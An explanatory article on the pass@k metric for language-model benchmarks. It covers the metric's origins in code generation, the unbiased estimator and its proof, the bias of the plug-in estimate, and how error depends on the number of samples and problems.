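# Pass@k: how it is estimated, how sample size affects it, and what pass@1 and pass@8 show about a model

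## What pass@k measures and where it came from

Pass@k is the probability that a language model gets at least one correct answer in k independent attempts at a problem, averaged over the problems in a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@8 gives a model credit for a problem if any of eight attempts is correct. The measure comes from research on code generation, where running a few tests shows whether an attempt works. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) calls it the de facto standard in that field. Researchers now use it for mathematics too.

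Pass@k makes sense for a language model, unlike a pocket calculator, because the model usually generates text by random sampling and can give a different answer on a second try.

### Why a second try can go differently

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the high scores. In the usual formula, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out, token i comes up with probability

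e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the model samples the first 73% of the time at temperature T = 1, more than 99% at T = 0.2, and about 62% at T = 2. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely token near the start can change the rest of the solution.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so in theory the answer should repeat exactly, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was server load. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions affects the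 last digits of a sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When the company's engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Differences in wording between a model's attempts at the same problem can change whether the answer is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write Python, and printed eight of its attempts at each of several random problems. Codex wrote a correct function for testing whether a number is prime in three of eight attempts. Three of the failures used the same plain loop over possible divisors, which wrongly counts 1 as prime. One of the correct answers was that loop with a check for 1 added. One of the eight attempts at splitting a string into words worked, and none of the eight attempts at counting vowels did.

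Codex may write a correct primality test on one attempt and fail on the next, so its performance on each problem is described by a success rate p, the probability that one attempt is correct given a fixed prompt, settings and marking method. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call this quantity "expected accuracy" and define it as the share of correct answers if one kept sampling the model on the same question forever. A single answer is a noisy sign of expected accuracy. Among the questions where their one sampled answer was wrong, expected accuracy ranged over the whole scale from 0 to 1.

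### From one attempt to k

A sample, or attempt, is one complete answer drawn at random from the model for a given prompt. A grader is the procedure that marks it right or wrong. For code this usually means unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the outputs; for mathematics it usually means comparison with a known answer. (Vocabulary varies. Anthropic, for example, calls a problem a "task" and an attempt a "trial".)

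A benchmark has N problems. For each problem, the evaluator draws n samples, of which c are correct, and k is the number of attempts that the score allows. The values n and k are easy to mix up. An evaluator who draws 200 samples per problem to report pass@1 has n = 200 and k = 1.

Suppose for now that p is known. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

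pass@k for one problem = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a benchmark, pass@k is the average of these values over the N problems:

pass@k = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

Chen and colleagues show three problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The first asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list. The second sums the odd numbers in even positions, and the third undoes a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. Putting their rates through the formula gives:

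| Problem | p (pass@1) | pass@8 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each element | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sum odd numbers in even positions | 0.170 | 0.775 | 1.000 |
| Undo the cipher | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.394 |
| Average of the three | 0.358 | 0.605 | 0.798 |

Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Putting the average success rate, 0.358, into the formula gives a pass@8 of 0.97, when the correct figure is 0.605. Extra attempts add little or nothing on the easy problem and only a little on the hard one, and averaging first hides this. The cipher problem needs 139 attempts before the chance of solving it at least once exceeds 50%. If p were exactly zero, no number of attempts would help.

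Yang and colleagues tested how much predictions of pass@k depend on knowing p itself. They predicted Qwen3-8B's pass@k on each question in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When they used only whether one sampled answer was right, the mean squared error was 0.05 at k = 1 and rose to 0.15 at k = 64. When they used expected accuracy instead, the error never exceeded 0.0005. That small error is nearly automatic, since the formula holds by construction for independent samples. The single-answer result is more useful because it shows that a test with one answer per question can give a decent pass@1 for the whole benchmark and still predict poorly what happens on retries.

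Two sets of questions with the same average can also hide different spreads of p. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. Results on any single table question were more consistent, while the table questions differed more from one another. With equal averages, that pattern leaves less for a second attempt to gain. (The logic task has only two possible answers, so there even a guesser profits from retries.)

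### Bias, variance and standard error

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from the number of samples, n, and the number that were correct, c. Chen and colleagues provided a formula for this that is now in general use. Judging such an estimate requires three terms from statistics, which can be explained with a coin.

Suppose the coin is fair, but the person testing it doesn't know that. She flips it ten times and reports the share of heads, which might be 0.4 or 0.7. If thousands of people did the same, their reports would average 0.5, the true value, so the method is called unbiased. The individual reports still vary. Their variance is the average squared distance from their mean, here 0.025. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.16, and gives the typical size of the random error in one report. For a share of heads, it equals √(p(1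 − p)/n), where p is the true probability of heads and n is the number of flips. With 100 flips it falls to 0.05, and halving that would take 400.

More flips or more testers reduce scatter but don't necessarily remove bias. Suppose each tester flips a fair coin until the first head, then reports one divided by the number of flips. Half of them report 1, a quarter report 1/2, an eighth report 1/3, and so on. The average is 0.69 rather than 0.5, however many people take part. An evaluator makes the same mistake by sampling a problem only until the first correct answer and reporting one divided by the number of attempts.

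### From SPoC to Codex

Before 2019, researchers mostly scored models that turn descriptions into longer programs by comparing the generated text with a reference solution. That is a poor test because two programs can look different and do the same thing. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) ran the programs instead. They collected 18,356 C++ programs from a competition website, paid crowdworkers to describe each line in plain words (pseudocode), and built a system to turn the descriptions back into working code. The system produced up to 100 candidate translations of each line, then tried combinations until one compiled and passed the public tests or the trials ran out. The final program also had to pass hidden tests.

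Kulal and colleagues called their measure "success rate at B", where B is the budget of trials. With 100 trials the success rate was 44.7%, compared with about 25% for the single most probable translation. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) used the same kind of budget on the same data. Chen and colleagues later credited Kulal's group with pass@k, which they described as counting a problem as solved if any of k generated programs passes its tests.

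The credit is fair, but SPoC's measure is not quite the same as pass@k. The SPoC system tried its candidates in order of probability, and in the better versions a compiler error on one trial guided the next. Because these trials were steps of a search rather than independent samples, 1 − (1 − p)^k does not describe them. The candidates also limited SPoC's success rate at any budget. In one of the two test sets, 44.8% of the programs contained at least one line with no correct translation among its candidates, so even an unlimited search could have solved at most about 55%.

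The Codex paper made the idea standard. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems by hand and released them as HumanEval. Each problem gives the model a function's name and a description of what it should do, and comes with 7.7 unit tests on average. The problems had to be new because Codex had trained on public code from GitHub, which contained solutions to many existing problems. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. GPT-3, the general-purpose model from the year before, solved none with one sample.

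Chen and colleagues presented repeated sampling as an approximation to real programming, where people try something, find the bug and try again. The approximation is loose, because programmers learn from a failed version, while the model generates each sample without seeing the earlier ones. Their HumanEval scores are now only of historical interest. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives HumanEval as an example of a benchmark that quickly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are now too close to tell them apart.

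### What the measure takes for granted

The formula multiplies failure probabilities, which is valid only if the attempts are independent draws with the same p, so no attempt can depend on the result of another. Independent samples can still look alike. A model that makes the same mistake in 95 of 100 samples may be drawing them independently with a low p. A fully deterministic model has a p of 0 or 1 on every problem, so its pass@k is the same for every k.

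A coding agent reads files, runs tests, looks at the errors and revises its work, perhaps dozens of times, before it submits an answer. This feedback is allowed because it all happens within one attempt. But the formula no longer holds if a second run starts with files or error messages left over from the first, so the evaluator has to reset the environment between runs.

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe the cruder error of treating the unit tests of a single submission as separate attempts. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets a perfect 1.000, although both programs failed. In their simulation with made-up agents, this way of counting gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct calculation from eight full runs gave 0.00 to 0.12. A simulation can't show how common the mistake is in published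 results.

The other assumption is that a grader can recognise a correct answer. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of the k answers is correct, but this helps a user only if someone or something can pick out the correct one.

Pass@1 measures how often a model succeeds, but a larger k is needed to see whether it can succeed at all. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) considered pass@1 right for chatbots, whose users don't want to wait. They objected, however, that many public leaderboards reported only pass@1 and so left out what a model could do with more computing time.

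The gap between pass@1 and pass@k depends on the model. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026) compared 15 models on writing code for quantum computers. The strongest models gained at most about 6 percentage points between pass@1 and pass@5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gained nothing on three of four test suites. Models specialised in quantum code gained up to 38 points, enough to reorder the lower half of the ranking. Five attempts are too few to conclude that the strongest models can't solve the problems they miss on the first attempt. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all five 97.5% of the time.

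## The unbiased estimator, step by step

Because p is unknown, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k for one problem from the number of samples, n, and the number correct, c:

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a when order doesn't matter. Four items form six pairs, for example, so C(4, 2) = 6. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates. The formula works for any k from 1 to n. (Going beyond n takes extra assumptions.)

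### Counting groups with no correct answer

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, labeled W, X, Y and Z, and only W is correct. The evaluator wants to estimate pass@2. Any two of the four attempts are a fair example of what a user with two tries might get, and there are six such pairs: WX, WY, WZ, XY, XZ and YZ. Three of them contain W, so the estimate is 3/6, or 0.5.

The formula does this count for any n, c and k. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n samples. A group fails only if all k of its members come from the n − c wrong samples, and there are C(n−c, k) such groups. Dividing C(n−c, k) by C(n, k) gives the share of groups that fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share that succeed. In the example, C(3, 2) = 3 of the 6 pairs fail.

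When k = 1, each group is a single sample, so the formula reduces to c/n, the observed success rate. When c = 0, it gives zero for every k, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this doesn't prove p is zero. Codex's success rate on the cipher problem was about 0.005, which makes its true pass@100 about 0.39. With 200 samples, a model with that rate has a 37% chance of getting none right, which gives a pass@100 estimate of 0, and another 37% chance of getting exactly one right, which gives an estimate of 0.5. Neither estimate is very accurate, but the estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repeats of the experiment approaches the true value.

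### The proof

If the n attempts are independent and have the same p, then c follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly i correct answers is C(n, i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i), because there are C(n, i) ways to arrange i correct and n − i incorrect answers, and each arrangement has probability p^i (1−p)^(n−i).

Chen and colleagues prove unbiasedness in an appendix by showing that the share of failing groups averages (1 − p)^k. Writing E for the average over repeated experiments, they begin by multiplying the share for each possible count i by the probability of that count:

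E[C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)] = Σ_{i=0}^{n−k} [C(n−i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i).

The sum stops at i = n − k because with more successes than that, fewer than k failures remain and no group can fail. The next line simplifies the three counting terms:

= Σ_{i=0}^{n−k} C(n−k, i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i).

This step uses the identity C(n, i) · C(n−i, k) = C(n, k) · C(n−k, i). Both sides equal the number of ways to label i of the n samples "correct" and k other samples "drawn". We get the left side if we assign the "correct" labels first, and the right side if we assign the "drawn" labels first. With n = 4, i = 1 and k = 2, the left side is 4 × 3 and the right side is 6 × 2, so both are 12.

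Every term now contains at least k factors of (1 − p), and k of them can move outside the sum:

= (1−p)^k · Σ_{i=0}^{n−k} C(n−k, i) p^i (1−p)^(n−k−i).

The remaining sum adds up the binomial probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so it equals 1. That leaves (1 − p)^k, and subtracting this from 1 gives pass@k.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that the estimator is unbiased using almost no algebra. Any k samples chosen without looking at the results are k independent attempts, so they include a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages the solved-or-not result over all groups of k samples. Each group's result has the same expected value, so the average has it too. This holds even though the groups overlap, because expected values add whether or not the results are independent. *Few Trials, Many Metrics*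 (2026) gives an equivalent proof that counts failures. The expected number of groups with no success is C(n, k)(1 − p)^k, and dividing by C(n, k) gives an expected failure rate of (1 − p)^k, which is 1 minus pass@k.

### Why averaging over groups reduces the noise

Statisticians call this kind of estimator a U-statistic. It averages a function of k observations over every k-element subset of the data, where the function's value doesn't depend on the order of the observations. Here the function is 1 if any of the k samples is correct and 0 otherwise. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the general definition and proves unbiasedness by the same addition of expected values.

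Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate pass@8 from 16 samples, 2 of them correct. She could split the samples into two blocks of eight in the order they arrived and report the share of blocks that contain a correct sample. She would report 1 if the two correct samples fell in different blocks and 0.5 if they fell in the same block. The order of arrival contains no information about p, so the difference between these reports is noise. Averaging over every possible group of eight removes this noise. Of the 12,870 groups, 3,003 contain no correct sample, so the estimate is 1 − 3,003/12,870 = 0.767.

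The 12,870 groups all reuse the same 16 samples, so averaging over them reduces the standard error far less than 12,870 independent tests would. If the true p is 1/8, the standard error for this problem is 0.47 with a single block of eight, 0.34 with two blocks, and 0.29 with all the groups.

No other unbiased estimator has lower variance. If an unbiased estimate depends on the order of the samples, averaging it over all orders can only reduce its variance, and the result depends only on c. Only one unbiased formula depends only on c. If there were two, their difference would average zero for every p, and because that average is a polynomial in p, the two formulas would have to agree for every c. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) reaches the same conclusion about minimum variance for estimates of a learning algorithm's error rate, using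 a 1948 result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. In that setting there are usually too many subsets to go through, so researchers have to use a random selection. The pass@k formula depends on the sample results only through c, so it can average over the roughly 9 × 10^58 groups of 100 in 200 samples without listing any of them.

Averaging over groups of k attempts also works when the grader gives partial marks. Walder and Karkhanis use the highest score in each group instead of checking whether any attempt is correct. Suppose four attempts score 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and k is 2. The highest score is 0.9 in three of the six possible pairs, 0.6 in two, and 0.3 in one. The expected best score from two attempts is therefore estimated at (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.3)/6 = 0.7.

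### Drawing exactly k samples

The simplest way to measure pass@8 is to draw eight samples per problem and count the problems with at least one success. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes this method as "high-variance and biased for small sample counts". The method does have high variance, but it is unbiased. A problem counts as solved with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k by definition, so the estimate is correct on average however small k is. The general formula gives the same estimate when n = k, since there is then only one group to average over. Chen and colleagues also list this method as unbiased, and they object to its variance.

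The mix-up matters in practice because the formula reduces variance only when n is larger than k. The documentation of AISBench, a benchmarking tool, says that unbiased estimation solves the high variance of direct sampling. It also says that users can't set n and k separately, and that both equal the number of answers requested per problem. With that setting, the formula returns exactly the same result as direct sampling, so the variance is unchanged.

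*HLS-Eval* (Abi-Karam and Hao, 2025), a benchmark for writing hardware designs in C++, drew five samples per design and reported both pass@1 and pass@5. When DeepSeek V3 wrote designs from descriptions, its pass@5 on the tests was 65.9%, meaning that 56 of the 85 designs had at least one version that passed. Its pass@1 of 63.3% makes fuller use of the same samples, because each design contributes the fraction of its five attempts that passed.

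### The plug-in estimator and its bias

The plug-in estimator puts the observed success rate, c/n, into the original formula, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. It agrees with the unbiased estimator at k = 1 but is too low on average for larger k.

Suppose a problem has p = 0.5 and we estimate pass@2 from two samples. The true value is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

| Correct samples (c) | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
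|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

With 16 samples, 2 correct and k = 8, the plug-in estimate is 1 − (14/16)^8 = 0.656, compared with 0.767 from the unbiased formula. As Chen and colleagues explain, the plug-in estimator treats the eight attempts as draws with replacement from the 16 results, so the same failure can come up twice and the chance of a failure stays at 14/16 on every draw. The unbiased formula treats them as draws without replacement, so the chance of another failure falls to 13/15 after one failure, 12/14 after two, and so on. Drawing the same failure again gives no information about how a new attempt would turn out.

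For k above 1, the plug-in estimate is lower than the true pass@k on average because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose the true p is 1/8, so that pass@8 is 0.656 and an evaluator with 16 samples expects two successes. If she gets three, the plug-in estimate rises by 0.15, to 0.810. If she gets only one, it falls by 0.25, to 0.403. Because the fall is larger than the rise, random errors in c/n that cancel on average still pull the estimate down. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* derives the bias this way from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of such a curve lies below the curve's value at the average. For pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, the curve p^k bends the other way. Milletarì and Kundu show that the plug-in estimate is then too high on average, and that the unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k).

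More samples shrink the bias because c/n strays less from p. This creates a problem of its own, since the score then depends on how many samples the evaluator could afford. For the same problem, with p = 1/8 and a true pass@8 of 0.656, the averages over repeated experiments are:

| Samples drawn (n) | Average plug-in estimate | Average unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.656 |
| 16 | 0.574 | 0.656 |
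| 40 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| 200 | 0.650 | 0.656 |

If two laboratories tested the same model on problems like this one, one with 16 samples and the other with 200, their plug-in scores would differ by about 7.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues warned of this discrepancy and noted that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k.

An unbiased estimate can be further from the truth than a biased one. In the two-sample table, the plug-in estimate is at least as close in every row, and when c = 1 it is exactly right while the unbiased formula gives 1. An estimate of 1 looks absurd for a model that has just failed half its attempts, but it offsets the quarter of cases in which both attempts fail and the estimate is 0. Similarly, if an evaluator gets 2 correct out of 16 and p really is 1/8, the plug-in figure of 0.656 is the true value and the unbiased figure of 0.767 is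 too high, but she can't know when this is the case.

The unbiased estimator is most useful on benchmarks with many problems. On 100 problems like the one in the two-sample table, the random errors largely cancel and the unbiased score is near 0.75. The plug-in score is near 0.625 because the plug-in estimator underestimates pass@k on average for each problem, and averaging over more problems doesn't remove that bias. For a single problem with few samples, someone who only wants a small typical error could reasonably choose the plug-in estimate.

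### Computing it

Typing the formula into a program as it stands can fail. A program that computes C(200, 100) from factorials needs 200!, a number with 375 digits, while ordinary floating-point arithmetic stops at about 309. Chen and colleagues avoid this by cancelling the common factors first:

C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) = Π_{i=n−c+1}^{n} (1 − k/i).

The product has one factor for each correct sample. With 16 samples, 2 correct and k = 8, the first correct sample escapes the eight drawn with probability 8/16. Given that, the second escapes with probability 7/15. Multiplying gives 0.233, and one minus that is 0.767 again, this time without any large numbers. In Python:

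```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    # n attempts at one problem, c of them correct
    if not 1 <= k <= n:
        raise ValueError("k must be between 1 and n")
    wrong = n - c
    if wrong < k:
        return 1.0
    all_fail = 1.0
    for i in range(wrong + 1, n + 1):
        all_fail *= 1 - k / i
    return 1 - all_fail
```

The second check handles the case with fewer than k wrong samples. If 10 of 16 samples are correct, only 6 are wrong, so any group of eight must include a correct one, and the estimate is 1. Like the 0 when c = 0, this is only an estimate, and the model could still fail on eight new tries.

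The first check is not in the version that Abi-Karam and Hao print, which follows the same method but starts by comparing n − c with k. That works as long as k is no larger than n. But if someone uses it to compute pass@8 from five samples, all of them wrong, n − c is 5, which is less than 8, and the function returns a perfect score.

### n counts attempts, not tests

The formula counts groups of attempts, so entering unit tests as attempts, an error that Jiang and colleagues documented, makes it count groups of tests instead. If one program passes 4 of its 10 tests and someone enters n = 10 and c = 4, the resulting "pass@5" of 0.976 is the chance that five tests picked at random include at least one that the program passes. That probability isn't useful, because a correct program has to pass all the tests. The right entries are n = 1 and c = 0, which give a pass@1 of 0 and no estimate for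 pass@5.

The false score also depends on the size of the test suite. A program that passes 2 of 5 tests gets a perfect score under the rule for n − c smaller than k, since three failed tests can't fill a group of five. A program that passes 40 of 100 tests would get 0.927.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as current practice among benchmarks for coding agents, but the implementation they examine is from their own framework, CodeBench. In their small trial on real software, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made one attempt at each of five bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from open-source projects. Its fixes passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but resolved only one of the five bugs. In one attempt, the program passed all 644 tests of existing behaviour but failed both tests of the fix. Counting these 646 tests as attempts would give a pass@1 of 0.997 and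 a pass@3 of exactly 1, even though the agent didn't fix the bug.

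## How the error depends on the number of samples and problems

A pass@k score is uncertain for two reasons. The evaluator draws only n samples per problem, which gives only an estimate of how often the model solves it. The benchmark also contains only N problems, which may be easier or harder than others of the same kind. Drawing more samples per problem reduces the first error but not the second.

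### Too few samples

With n = k, the estimate for each problem is either 1 or 0. The variance of such a result is the chance of a 1 times the chance of a 0, so for one problem

variance = (1−p)^k · [1 − (1−p)^k].

When p = 0.1 and k = 8, all eight attempts at a problem fail with probability 0.43, so the true pass@8 is 0.57. An evaluator who makes only those eight attempts will report either 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.245 and a standard error of 0.50.

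Drawing more than k samples helps, and Milletarì and Kundu derive exactly how much. Pick two groups of k attempts at random from the same n samples. If the groups share r attempts, they contain 2k − r different attempts between them, and both groups fail with probability (1−p)^(2k−r). Two groups with no attempt in common would both fail with probability (1−p)^(2k). The gap between these probabilities measures how far the overlap ties the groups' results together, and averaging it over all possible overlaps gives the variance of the unbiased estimator:

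variance = Σ_{r=1}^{k} [C(k, r) · C(n−k, k−r) / C(n, k)] · [(1−p)^(2k−r) − (1−p)^(2k)].

The first bracket is the chance that the groups share exactly r attempts. When n = k they always share all k, and the sum reduces to the simpler formula above.

For n much larger than k, a shorter expression is close enough:

variance ≈ k² p (1−p)^(2k−1) / n.

Walder and Karkhanis derive this formula from Hoeffding's theory of U-statistics. *MaP* (2025), a framework for evaluating models during pre-training, uses the delta method, which is easier. The observed success rate c/n has variance p(1−p)/n. The slope of 1 − (1−p)^k with respect to p is k(1−p)^(k−1), so a small error in c/n is multiplied by that amount. Multiplying the variance by the square of the slope gives the formula.

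For p = 0.1 and k = 8, the two versions compare like this:

| Samples drawn (n) | Exact standard error | Large-n formula |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.495 | 0.406 |
| 16 | 0.314 | 0.287 |
| 32 | 0.212 | 0.203 |
| 64 | 0.147 | 0.143 |
| 200 | 0.082 | 0.081 |

Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 cuts the error from about 0.50 to just under 0.15. The large-n formula is nearly right at 64 samples, but it underestimates the error by 18% at n = k, a setting many evaluators use.

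The slope is largest on hard problems. For k = 8, it is close to 8 when p is near zero, 3.8 at p = 0.1, 1 at about p = 0.26, and 0.06 at p = 0.5. Pass@8 therefore magnifies any error in the estimated success rate on hard problems and nearly eliminates it on easy ones. With 64 samples at p = 0.1, the standard error is 0.04 for pass@1 and 0.15 for pass@8. At p = 0.5, it is 0.06 for pass@1 and about 0.004 for pass@8.

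Whether a pass@k estimate has lower variance than a single trial depends on n and p, although *MaP* concludes that its variance is drastically lower. At p = 0.1, a single attempt scored 0 or 1 has a standard error of 0.30, which is smaller than the error of a pass@8 estimate from 8 or even 16 samples. Drawing many samples reduces the variance, but a larger k can offset this reduction.

### What eight failures rule out

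If a model fails all eight of its attempts at a problem, its estimated pass@8 is 0. To calculate the standard error, an evaluator would normally substitute c/n for p in the variance formula, but Milletarì and Kundu note that this also gives 0 when c = 0. The evaluator's software will then report a score of 0 ± 0, which wrongly suggests that the estimate has no uncertainty.

Eight failures in a row have probability (1−p)^8. That drops to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31, so at 95% confidence she can rule out only success rates above 0.31. (This bound is one-sided. The upper end of an interval with 2.5% in each tail is 0.37.)

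The consequence for pass@8 is worse. A model with p = 0.31 solves the problem at least once in eight attempts 95% of the time. An estimated pass@8 of zero from eight samples is therefore compatible with a true pass@8 as high as 0.95. In general the upper bound on pass@k after n straight failures is 1 − 0.05^(k/n):

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on p | Upper bound on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
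| 16 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.046 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.015 | 0.11 |

For n above 30 or so, 3/n is a good shortcut for the bound on p.

These bounds hold for one problem at a time. If a model never solves 12 of a benchmark's 30 problems, one or two of the 12 could well have success rates near 0.3. But if all 12 did, the chance of seeing no success on any of them would be 0.05^12. Evaluators may want to spend extra samples on the unsolved problems, but *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) warns that if n depends on the results, they can't analyse the counts as if every problem had the same n.

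### Too few problems

The choice of problems adds to the error when a claim covers more problems than were tested. It adds error to "This model solves 60% of competition problems", because the tested problems are a sample from a much larger supply. It adds none to "This model scored 60% on the 2025 exam", which is about a fixed list of problems.

For a fixed list, only sampling noise counts. If v_i is the variance of the estimate for problem i, the variance of the benchmark score is

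(1/N²) Σ_i v_i,

and enough samples can push it as close to zero as anyone likes. For the wider claim there is a second term. Write τ² for the variance of the true pass@k values among all problems of this kind, and v for the average sampling variance. The score's variance is then

(τ² + v) / N.

Milletarì and Kundu derive this for pass@1 and point out that larger k requires the spread of each problem's pass@k instead. Drawing more samples reduces v but doesn't change τ², while adding problems reduces the error from both.

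When n = k, the second formula simplifies because every problem scores either 0 or 1. If the true average pass@k is P, τ² + v equals P(1 − P), however the difficulty is spread. A score of 60% on 30 problems therefore has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/30), or 8.9 percentage points, and the range within two standard errors runs from 42% to 78%. On 164 problems, the size of HumanEval, the standard error is 3.8 points.

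How that error divides between the two sources does depend on the spread. Suppose a model has a pass@8 of 1 on 12 of 30 problems, 0.5 on another 12, and 0 on the last 6. The average is 60%. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Samples per problem | For these 30 problems | For problems of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| 64 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.8 |

Taking eight times as many samples makes the score on the fixed list quite precise but hardly improves the estimate for the larger supply of competition problems. Using the same 1,920 attempts on 240 such problems, with eight samples each, would reduce the error of that estimate to 3.2 points. New competition problems are hard to find and samples are easy to generate, which is presumably why evaluators add samples instead. Milletarì and Kundu add that the formula treats the problems as independent draws from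 the larger supply, and no amount of sampling corrects for a list that represents it badly.

A common mistake is to treat every attempt as independent. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and 20 attempts at each task. Pooling all 400 results gave a standard error of 2.5 points for pass@1, while grouping the results by task gave 7.3. Sampling noise alone contributed 2.0 points, so the pooled error is somewhat too large for these 20 tasks and far too small for tasks in general. It also keeps shrinking as attempts are added, even though the number of tasks stays the same.

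The easiest correct method for the wider claim is to take the variance of the N per-problem estimates, divide by N, and take the square root. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) computes its error bars this way and describes them as showing variation across problems and not across repeated generations. They actually show both, because the sampling noise in each per-problem estimate widens the spread. The method therefore includes both τ² and v without having to separate them.

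*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, treats the list of problems as fixed and calculates the worst-case sampling noise by assuming that every problem has the p that maximises the variance. It concludes that 2k to 4k samples per problem are enough. For k = 8 and 30 problems, the worst-case 95% margin is about 12 points at n = 2k and 8 points at n = 4k. Real noise is lower because many problems are either easy or nearly impossible for the model, so the rule is reasonable for comparing scores on the same list, though it doesn't account for error from the choice of problems.

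### Bootstrapping over problems

An evaluator can also get an error bar without a formula, by bootstrapping. From the pass@k estimates for the N problems, she draws N at random with replacement, so some problems come up more than once and others not at all. She averages the N estimates and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those averages is her interval.

When problems are resampled to estimate the error, each problem's samples stay together. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business tasks for AI agents called Thinkingbox, computes its pass@1 intervals by resampling tasks and keeping all 20 outcomes of each. It adds no separate term for sampling noise, and none is needed, because each task's observed results already include that noise.

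Resampling the attempts within each problem biases the pass@k estimate when k is above 1. In the earlier example, with 2 correct samples out of 16, redrawing the samples with replacement and applying the unbiased formula each time gives pass@8 estimates that average 0.656, the biased plug-in figure, instead of 0.767.

The bootstrap is useful for quantities that have no simple error formula. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a "recovery rate", the ratio of one pass@1 difference to another, on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The rate is 90.5%, with a bootstrap interval from 77.0% to 108.6%. On the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023 alone, the interval runs from 63.8% to 120.9%, too wide to tell whether the model recovered two-thirds of the gain or all of it.

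A bootstrap resamples only the results the benchmark produced. If a model solves all 30 problems, every resample also scores 100%, and the confidence interval has zero width.

### Comparing two models

Most evaluations compare two models, so the error of the difference between their scores matters more than the error of each score. If both models attempt the same problems, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. To benefit from this, the evaluator computes the difference on each problem, then the standard error of the mean of those N differences. In a bootstrap, she scores both models on the same resampled problems each time, as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* does.

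Suppose model A solves 18 of 30 problems and model B solves 21, with n = k. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a gap of 10 points with a standard error of 12. But if B solved every problem that A solved plus three more, the paired standard error is only 5.5 points. (Pairing usually helps, but it would make things worse if the models tended to succeed on opposite problems.)

A similar contrast appears in real data from Milletarì and Kundu, who compare a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox. On 98 retail tasks, pass@1 was 64.0% ± 4.1 before and 67.9% ± 4.2 after (± standard error). The gain was 3.9 ± 0.8 points, which is much clearer evidence of a difference than the two separate standard errors suggest.

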